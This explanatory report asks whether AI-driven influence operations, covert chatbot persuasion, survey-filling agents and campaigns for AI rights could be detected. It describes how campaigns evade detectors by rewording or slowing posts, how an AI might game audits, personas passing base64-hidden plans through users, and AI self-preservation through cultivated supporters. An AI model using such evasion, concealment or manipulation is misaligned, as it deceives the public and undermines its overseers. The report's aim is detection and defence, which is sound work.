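In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran that test with simpler campaigns. They collected about a million real messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and mixed in invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels. An AI model wrote all the campaign posts, plus ten ordinary posts per channel per day as cover. None of the invented posts appeared on Telegram, and the researchers knew exactly which channels were fake.

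The table gives AUC scores, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Easy campaign | After the campaign adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy and paste | 0.36–0.53 when each rewords the message |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts spread over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.00 when posts carry the same link | No use when posts carry no link |
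| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vague campaign post a day |

The first three signals fail against changes that take an AI no effort. The fourth uses software that represents the meaning of a post as a list of numbers, so it can match a claim with its paraphrase or even its Russian translation. It found every campaign that posted four times a day. Changing how the accounts talk doesn't hide their shared aim if they all keep pressing the same claim.

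A campaign can hide even that by slowing down. The detector's AUC was 0.87, but at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to a quiet campaign. The others were real channels that happened to resemble each other more than the campaign's channels did. An AI willing to spread its message a quarter as often could therefore escape this detector.

The fake channels in this test had only two weeks of history, and none of them reacted to being watched, so a real swarm might be harder to find. But the detectors used only public posts, and platforms can see much more.

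### How companies caught real campaigns

The best public evidence on real AI-assisted campaigns comes from AI companies' threat reports. In these reports, the first clue was often something other than a pattern in the posts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from this user described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the progress report and found it on several platforms, where almost nobody had noticed it. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the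 most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The operators reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

This large operation came to light because one user edited reports with an OpenAI model. OpenAI's models do not appear to have written any of the posts, and the operation reportedly ran Chinese models on its own machines. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models instead, OpenAI would not have seen any of the operation's activity.

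A tip from Meta, the owner of Facebook, led OpenAI to a second campaign, which it named "No Bell". A ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote articles and posts about African politics for Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. The largest page had about 3,000 followers. The articles did better, because real African news websites published them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Investigators found 53 articles with this byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

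Other traces would have remained in this case even if the operators had reworded the posts. Facebook showed that people in Russia and Ukraine managed some of the pages. One page, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it. In another Russian-speaking campaign, which defended an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, the operators registered all of their fake news pages within two days.

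OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign in which account history also helped investigators. They linked two groups of accounts on X because one group reposted the other's content and both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Their posts got little or no response.

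The campaign with the highest impact rating relied on real people. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operation ran a research organisation through an invented person called Mia Clark and hired local staff, who apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of 6 on a scale of how far campaigns spread, the first it had placed at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Much of what the organisation published was the work of different staff members writing in their own words, so a search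 for similar accounts would have found little. A misaligned AI could hire people in the same way.

Figures for reach need to be interpreted carefully in all these cases. Two TikTok videos from an earlier campaign had 25,000 likes between them, but OpenAI warned that the operators had written many of the comments and might have faked the likes too. Reach also depends heavily on the account posting. In one Russian operation, a single prompt produced seven posts, six of which appeared on different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, for a post by an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for a post by an account with more than 600,000 followers. An AI trying to reach a large audience would therefore have a reason to buy, hack or borrow established accounts, or to build its own over several months.

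A bought or hacked account may change its habits abruptly, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes looking for such changes. Payments could also expose coordinated accounts, because a platform can check whether supposedly unrelated accounts use the same card. The Chinese operators, for example, planned to buy Facebook advertising. But a swarm that built up its own accounts slowly and bought no advertising would avoid both checks.

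People ran all of these campaigns, and these are only the ones that were caught. If a misaligned AI were behind one, the closest equivalent to the operators' paperwork would be the AI's own logs. Its provider could read those logs while the AI was on the provider's servers, but could not read the logs of a copy that had escaped to rented machines.

### Fans, activists and busy news days

Groups of real people produce the same patterns as coordinated campaigns. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends, memes and hashtags lead people to act alike through emotion or shared identity. Activists often agree on a message and a time to post it. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025), a study of TikTok during an election, concluded that a significant share of the similar behaviour it detected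 probably involved no coordination, partly because TikTok encourages people to copy each other.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the fake channels and counted how many real channels it flagged by mistake. It flagged at most 0.3% of real channels when campaigns posted four times a day, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect. At that rate, with 10 fake channels among about 195 real ones, an analyst would get a list of 8 fake channels and 32 real ones.

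On a whole platform, fake channels would be much rarer. If 1 channel in 1,000 belonged to a campaign, Bayes' rule gives a flagged channel about a 21% chance of being fake when the campaign is loud and about 0.5% when it is quiet.

The detectors also made more mistakes with some political groups than with others. In the quiet case, the detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough. But channels that repeat the same few sources were the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and a platform that removed every flagged channel would silence some political communities far more than others.

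Detection gets even harder when a campaign succeeds in persuading people. In a separate simulation, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had AI play ordinary channels that read the campaign's posts. Between 10 and 15 of these channels began repeating its claims in their own words, and the detector then mistook many of them for members of the campaign, though nobody controlled them.

The detector failed almost completely in that simulation because one language model had written for all the ordinary channels, which made them about 40 times more alike than real ones. As more people use AI to write their posts, real accounts may also become more alike, which would make even conspicuous campaigns harder to find.

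Some organised campaigns include genuine supporters. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe how Ethiopia's government promoted its version of events on Twitter during the civil war of 2020 to 2022, and how supporters at home and abroad willingly joined in. Software could correctly identify these accounts as coordinated, but it could not distinguish paid activists from volunteers. Even proof that one operator runs a group of accounts would rarely show whether that operator is a person or an AI.

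### What outsiders can see

Researchers outside the platforms have only a small part of this evidence. On Telegram, which is fairly open, Antonakaki and Ioannidis could download every message from a public channel, with its time, view count and the source of anything it forwarded. They could not see private groups, and they collected no data on subscribers. Telegram also publishes no list of accounts it has removed, so researchers have no confirmed campaigns to test their methods on, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to invent some.

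Other platforms show different information. X displays view counts, and Facebook shows where a page's managers are and the page's former names, though not for every page. In the Argentine case, four of the six fake news pages showed a location. Olejnik and colleagues describe researchers' access in general as restricted and fragmented, with few chances to follow a campaign across platforms.

Researchers can also lose evidence by collecting data late. Those who studied TikTok collected theirs some time after the election, and users or the platform may have deleted posts in the meantime. A platform's own staff can watch accounts as they act, and can also see login addresses, devices and payments, which a language model can't disguise just by writing differently.

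Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously and let outsiders audit them. They doubt platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money.

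## Would opinion surveys reveal mass persuasion by AI?

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to McQue's (2026) *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. A chatbot could nudge each user's opinions in private conversations, leaving no coordinated fake accounts for anyone to find. Regular opinion surveys would probably catch a large and sudden shift, but they would probably miss a small one, and they can't show who caused it. Testing the chatbots themselves looks more promising.

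### How far one conversation moves people

The largest experiment is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers contacted some of the people who had talked to GPT-4o again a month later, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

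Views of well-known politicians are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of that rise lasted a month, and puts the usual effect of political advertising on votes at less than one point. In Canada, the share of people who intended to vote for the model's candidate rose by 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 points for Pierre Poilievre. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was over 10 points, perhaps because few voters had a settled view.

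The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information, some of it false. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra checkable claim added about 0.3 points of persuasion. Under the most persuasive settings, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. An AI running a mass campaign therefore has little reason to give each person a different argument, which makes the campaign easier to detect by asking the AI the same questions the public asks.

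A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human experts over 18,978 conversations. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. So an AI loses much of its advantage if it pretends to be a person and has to type like one, but a chatbot that people know to be an AI can keep it.

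### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. According to Nature Asia, those in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, such a conversation happens only if someone brings up politics.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a chatbot service and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used a normal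 chatbot during those eight weeks, and one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, towards the side argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Average movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Typical amount written about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

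The hidden chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and their views moved no further. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than arguments do.

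These users were also slightly more likely than people with a normal chatbot to say that theirs was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A chatbot that pushed harder would presumably be easier to notice.

This is the best available evidence on everyday use, and it is reassuring about one threat, a company that quietly adds an instruction to its chatbot. It is less reassuring about a misaligned AI, because the researchers told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training could make a model considerably more persuasive. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with one assistant, although the effect did not clearly grow from week to week. A shift of one point can also decide a close election.

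### How small a change can a poll detect?

Suppose that half the population supports a policy. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people would measure that support with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The difference between two such polls has a standard error of 1.6 × √2, or about 2.2 points, because both results vary by chance. By convention, a measured change is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error, which here is about 4.4 points. The two polls can therefore miss a smaller change, and they would detect a real change of 2 points only about 15% of the time.

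To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, a pollster needs this many people in each poll:

number of people = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (change)²

The 0.84 is what gives the 80% chance. Because the change is squared, halving it makes the required poll four times as large.

| Real change | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
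| 0.5 points | 156,800 |

If half of all adults used chatbots and hidden persuasion moved each user's chance of supporting a policy by one percentage point, national opinion would move by half a point. Two polls would need more than 300,000 people between them to have a good chance of detecting that. That number accounts only for random sampling error. Poll results can also shift because pollsters reword questions or because the kinds of people who agree to answer change over time.

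Large-scale open persuasion would be much easier to see. If half of all adults had a conversation as effective as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, opinion could move by about 10 points, and two ordinary polls would show it. But if the effect faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only about 4 points would remain a month later. A monthly poll could miss most of the shift, and if an AI acted in the last days before a vote, there might be no time for another poll.

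### Following the same people

Much of the chance variation between two polls comes from asking different people. A panel reduces this variation by asking the same people each time. Suppose that between two surveys 6% of people switch to supporting a policy and 4% switch away from it, a net change of 2 points. A panel of about 2,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting this change, while two separate polls would need 19,600 people in total to have the same chance.

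Even so, researchers using a panel struggled to detect an effect, although they knew exactly what to look for. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants in seven of the eight weeks, with over 2,300 answering each time, and found no statistically detectable effect in any weekly survey. At the end, they had 2,566 respondents and estimated an effect of 1 point on the monthly payment (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). They found a small effect that probably wasn't chance only when they combined three questions. An outside pollster would not know which policy the AI was promoting and would not have a comparison group whose chatbots were known to be normal.

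The nearest substitute for such a group is people who rarely use chatbots. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 46% among heavy users and from 38% to 41% among light users, heavy users have moved 3 points further. Comparing the changes removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a speech that everyone heard. It needs more people because both groups' changes are uncertain. If people switched at the same rate as in the panel above, detecting a 2-point difference between the groups' changes would take about 3,900 people in each group.

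But heavy and light users differ in other ways. Heavy users may be younger or more likely to work with computers, so news about AI replacing office workers could push them towards supporting basic income without any chatbot arguing for it. People who are already changing their minds may also ask a chatbot more questions. Researchers can adjust for age and occupation, but not for differences they haven't measured. A chatbot company could avoid this problem by keeping a random group of users on an older model and surveying both groups, as long as the older model wasn't persuading users in the same way.

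An average can also hide movement in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared the political slant of online comments before and after ChatGPT's release. It estimated that liberal commenters moved slightly to the left and conservative ones slightly to the right. An AI trying to divide a country could produce the same pattern, and the national average might hardly change.

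### Why a shift does not name its cause

Public opinion sometimes changes quickly for obvious reasons. In a 2017 poll for the Finnish broadcaster Yle, 19% of Finns wanted their country to join NATO. In a poll taken as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 53% did, and by May 76% did. Finns were responding to their neighbour's invasion of Ukraine, but anyone who had seen only the numbers might have suspected manipulation.

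Smaller changes are common too. In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined over a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once over about half a century. Answers to more than half of the questions showed no significant change, but answers to hundreds of others did, all before chatbots existed. Events, party leaders and the media can move opinion, and a chatbot that repeats a popular argument may be reflecting a change in opinion instead of causing it.

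Suppose that a 5-point shift in opinion would appear in 90% of cases of mass AI persuasion and, over the same period, on 20% of issues where there was none. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so by Bayes' rule, seeing such a shift would raise the probability of mass AI persuasion from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 220. Even without any AI persuasion, a search of 100 issues would find about 20 such shifts.

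Even evidence that AI conversations had changed people's minds would not point to a misaligned AI, because people may have directed the AI to persuade. American campaigns, for example, used AI to text with voters before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

### When an AI answers the survey

An AI could also interfere with the surveys themselves. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. The agent evaded the standard checks for bots 99.8% of the time.

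A small number of such agents could mislead a pollster. Suppose real opinion is evenly split, and 88 of a poll's 1,000 respondents are agents that all give the same answer. The poll will show 54.4% support for that answer, which looks like a significant change from an earlier result of 50%. Agents could also hide a real change of about the same size by giving the answer that was losing support. A misaligned AI might prefer hiding a change to faking one, since a poll that shows nothing unusual is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

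Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey from a supplied link is much easier than joining a survey company's panel unnoticed. Companies such as Prolific keep a history of each member and check their devices, so an agent would need a believable record, and a group of agents would have to avoid looking coordinated. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents others from checking the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific while another used to advise it. Those are reasons for caution, but their distinction is sound. Westwood showed that an agent can pass as a respondent, but not how many could go undetected for months in a well-run panel.

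AI agents seem to be rare in online surveys so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study, again with authors from Prolific, which found that they were not yet infiltrating survey data. Human fraud is the older problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that researchers who investigated apparent bots found people abroad filling in surveys for money. Pollsters can reduce both risks by selecting people from address lists and contacting them by post or in person. This costs more, but AI agents can't volunteer to take part.

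### Testing the chatbots instead

A chatbot that persuades millions of people has to produce persuasive text, which outsiders can collect by asking it questions. If a normal chatbot mentions basic income in 1% of its answers to questions about the economy and a slanted one mentions it in 10%, about 100 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such an audit would cost far less than a poll of 9,800 people, and it could detect the slant before anyone had changed their mind.

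*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes one way to check whether a chatbot has changed. An auditor asks it the same political questions on two dates, repeating each question several times on each date. Software measures how similar in meaning the two sets of answers are on average. The auditor then shuffles answers between the sets many times. If the real sets are less similar than almost all of the shuffled ones, something about the chatbot has probably changed.

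They tested this by adding hidden instructions that gave models religious beliefs or belief in a political conspiracy theory. In 95% to 100% of cases, the method correctly judged whether the instructions had changed, including when the model was told not to mention the conspiracy. It made no mistakes in 50 comparisons using a real set of instructions from Grok 4, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

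However, the method assumes that the underlying model stays the same, and companies replace their models every few months. Each new model would set off the alarm and could also introduce a slant. The method would miss any slant that was there from the beginning. At the usual threshold, an auditor who checked 100 topics would get about five false alarms each time.

Other audits look for a slant directly by giving a chatbot matching requests from opposite sides. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models, for example, to criticise Christianity and Islam, or to argue for and against Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write an equally sweeping one of Islam. Each answer might look reasonable until the two are compared. On the study's measure of balanced tone, where 100% is perfect, seven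 leading models scored between 25% and 47%.

Companies' own tests give a much better impression. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any political bias. Leading models scored between 66% and 97% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Fortune (2025) reported. The tests cover different models and define bias differently, so their scores can't be compared directly. Both also use AI models as graders, and the choice of grader can affect the scores. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, some results changed when GPT-5 replaced Anthropic's own model as the grader, most of all for Meta's Llama 4. An auditor who suspects an AI is misaligned should use graders from several developers, since a misaligned grader might rate answers that share its slant as unbiased. Changes over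 time on the same test are probably more informative than any single score.

An audit's results also depend on the task the models are given. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked models to improve people's social media posts without changing the meaning. The edits still shifted posts in particular directions, such as towards gun control. These shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the models' stated opinions. On atheism, the stated opinions were favourable but the edits tended to go against it, so an auditor who asked only for opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

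Models from different companies also had largely similar slants, which Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest may reflect overlapping training data. A slant shared by many chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they are working together. An audit can sometimes find the cause of a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a feature on X in which Grok explains posts supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. They could trace this to one guideline because X had published the feature's instructions. A slant that came from training would be much harder to explain.

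The most serious weakness of audits is that a misaligned AI might recognise them. It could give balanced answers to new accounts that ask a list of political questions, and save its persuasion for people it has talked to for months. Auditors could respond by running realistic accounts for months or asking users to donate their conversations. The provider can check real conversations directly, as OpenAI did for its estimate, but outsiders then have to trust the provider.

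If an audit finds a slant, publishing a credible warning could weaken a persuasion campaign before anyone knows who or what is behind it. People are less persuaded by chatbots they consider politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

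## Is it a warning sign when people campaign for AI systems?

An AI trying to avoid shutdown would benefit from people who argued for keeping it running. Thousands of people have already protested against the withdrawal of one OpenAI model, and a few groups demand legal rights for AI systems. Nearly all of them are probably sincere, and they would act in much the same way whether or not an AI was planning a takeover, so their campaigning is very weak evidence of a takeover attempt. How a campaign began and who pays for it are more informative.

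### Who campaigns, and for what

The largest campaign has been to keep GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and that many users found unusually warm. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. About six months later, on 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again and did not bring it back, despite a larger protest.

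For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, published between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Among the posts that made a demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% included a call for access to the model. Another 21% included objections to changes in how the model behaved, such as OpenAI's practice of switching emotional conversations to a different model. Only 12% mentioned rights or welfare, a category that covered humans as well as AI. These percentages are rough because the posts were sorted by GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, and Wu has not finished checking the results.

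The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, so that people could keep it without OpenAI having to run it.

AI rights groups are much smaller. The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) has, by its own count, three human members and seven AI members. All seven AIs run on GPT-4o, according to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*. Michael Samadi, an entrepreneur, founded the group in December 2024 after long conversations with a ChatGPT persona called Maya, according to Crouse's *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (2025). The group maintains that it was the AIs who wanted it to exist.

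Communities have also formed around chatbot personas, the characters that a model plays in conversation. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched by hand through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found users who posted on behalf of a persona that claimed to be self-aware. Many of these personas were preoccupied with spirals and "recursion". *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's shorter account for the AI education group CivAI, reports that in about 30% of cases the user and the persona went on to start a project. Some wrote "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others wrote "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to recreate it on another model. Others campaigned for AI rights, above all for memory that lasts between conversations. Lopez looked for striking cases and had no comparison group, so the 30% applies only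 to the accounts Lopez found, not to chatbot users in general.

Researchers concerned with AI welfare are uncertain whether AI systems can suffer, and mostly want people to investigate the question and take modest precautions in the meantime. Some work inside the industry. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* notes that Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude state that the company "genuinely cares about Claude's well-being".

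Lobbying by AI companies and their executives is different because it seeks freedom for the companies, not their models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, and a committee supporting Donald Trump, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). An opposing campaign, QuitGPT, counted 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT, over a hundred times the number of accounts Wu found posting for #keep4o. Weaker regulation might make a takeover easier, but a company has an obvious reason to want it without prompting from its AI.

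### How common are these views?

Many people sympathise with AI rights in principle. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported that in the 2023 wave of a recurring American survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings, and 71% agreed that it would deserve respect. Those questions were about a hypothetical being, and in the next wave, in late 2024, 17% thought sentient AI already existed.

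In that wave, 66% also supported a ban on developing sentient AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Someone can consistently want to protect such beings and to prevent companies from making them. A power-seeking AI would be strange to promote both views, which is some evidence that the sympathy has other sources. The figures also depend on who answers. On Prolific, an online panel, 11% thought sentient AI existed and 57% supported the ban.

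Support for strong AI rights is rare even among people who confide in chatbots. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 such people, in which 38% favored limited rights, 34% favored no rights, and 8% favored rights similar to those of humans.

Emotional attachment to AI is common enough to produce a campaign many times the size of #keep4o. Rainie and Husser (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Companions* that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 17% described it as somewhat like a friend or confidant. That is 4.6% of adult internet users, or more than 10 million people. If one in a thousand of them protested when a company withdrew their favourite model, there would be over 10,000 protesters, even if no AI had asked for help.

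### Four explanations and what each predicts

People could campaign for an AI system because of moral conviction, attachment to a product, commercial interest or influence by the AI itself. These explanations lead to different predictions, but more than one can be true at once. For example, a chatbot may lead a user to love it and to believe that it suffers.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
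|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Concern for any system that might suffer, whoever made it; demands for research and better treatment; campaigning that outlasts any one product |
| Attachment to a product | Concern for one model; protests that peak when the company changes or withdraws it; demands for access |
| Commercial interest | Money from companies or investors; demands that would increase sales or reduce regulation |
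| Influence by the AI | The AI raises the subject first; unconnected users make the same unusual demands soon after a model changes; demands for the AI's own memory, money or freedom from oversight |

#keep4o fits attachment best. Posts peaked when OpenAI removed the model in August 2025 and again when it retired the model in February 2026. The most common reasons that Wu found for keeping it were trust and a continuing relationship (37% of posts that gave a reason) and its style of conversation (31%). Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found attachment in about 27% of them and dependence on the model for work in about 13%. In comments from the same month, collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user described the old model as "like a friend of my heart".

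People often become attached to products that have no goals. In November 2026, users petitioned OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's older voice mode and its nine voices (*Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, 2026). They gave practical reasons such as work, education and accessibility, so there is no need to assume that the voices persuaded them to campaign.

The persona communities are harder to explain by attachment alone. Lopez found almost none before January 2025, then a sudden surge at the start of April, a few days after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. People with very different interests began to write about the same themes, and some were upset to discover that others had published what they thought was a private insight. The timing suggests that something in the model's output set off the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model had a purpose. Lopez considered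 whether the personas were friends, parasites or enemies laying the groundwork for a takeover, and thought they had most likely become parasitic without any human or AI intending it.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that "misguided altruism" would better explain the users' behavior. It is natural for people who believe a sentient being is in trouble to post strange texts on its behalf, and an explanation that ignores this belief omits their reason for acting. Lopez replied that many were also motivated by a sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. Both explanations could be true of the same person. Lopez and the commenter disagree mainly about whether to call the relationship parasitic, and agree that chatbots helped spread the belief.

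### Which signs separate the explanations?

Campaign messages written by an AI are nearly useless as a warning sign, though they are the most obvious one. After GPT-4o's first removal, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the messages asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o". But people who love a chatbot use it to write things, whether or not it has steered them. If 80% of users whom an AI had steered would send such a message, and 60% of ordinary fans would too, then by Bayes' rule the message would raise by only a third the odds that its sender had been steered.

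It would be more telling if the *argument* had begun with the chatbot. A full transcript shows who first mentioned the chatbot's retirement or its rights, and whether the user had been leading up to it. Even then, the cause might be sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that agrees too much can lead a rational user into a false belief. In the model, this can happen even if the chatbot states only facts, because it can choose which ones to mention, and even if the user knows it might be flattering them. CivAI describes a user who spent six months believing that ChatGPT might be conscious. When challenged, ChatGPT said it had been trying to please. That explanation is no more reliable than its earlier claims, but it is consistent with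 sycophancy.

Shared themes also need not be a sign of coordination. Claims of AI sentience come up repeatedly in the conversations examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), some of which began as science fiction or story writing. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers developed prompts that spread from one AI model to another and noticed that consciousness, persistence, resonance and a coming "great convergence" kept appearing in the successful ones, whatever their actual message. Lopez's personas use very similar language. Such language may spread well among language models without anyone coordinating it, or the models may have learned it from the many persona texts that people posted online in 2025.

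Instructions that pass between users' chatbots are stronger evidence, especially if the users can't read them. Lopez found two personas talking on Reddit through users who copied and pasted their messages. At one point the personas switched to base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, so the users presumably no longer knew what they were posting. Lopez decoded the messages and found a rule against violence and a publicity schedule of three posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week. The messages also listed roles for human recruits, whose first task was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report what happened.

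A person cannot sincerely endorse a message they can't read, so sharing one is evidence against ordinary advocacy in a way that sharing readable AI-written text is not. It could still be role play. Models produce elaborate fiction when a conversation invites it, and Lopez thought the personas' plans for replacing civilisation were mostly silly. It would also be suspicious if an AI urged its supporters to keep a campaign secret, because campaigners normally want attention. Members of #keep4o, for example, have made their campaign as public as they could.

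Concealed funding distinguishes paid campaigns from sincere ones but does not show who is paying. The funder might be a company, a foreign government or an AI with a cryptocurrency account. Even the campaign's staff may not know who the funder is, as in the Russian operation in Latin America.

What campaigners demand may also be a warning sign. Welfare researchers typically ask for studies and humane treatment, while a power-seeking AI would have more use for access, money and autonomy. But this test gives a false alarm for #keep4o, whose members mostly want access so they can use the product. The "autonomy" in a fifth of their demands is the user's freedom to choose a model, not freedom for the AI. The persona communities do ask for freedom for the AI. One "AI Bill of Rights" that Lopez found lists rights to existence, autonomy, memory and continuity, and refusal, alongside compassionate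 treatment.

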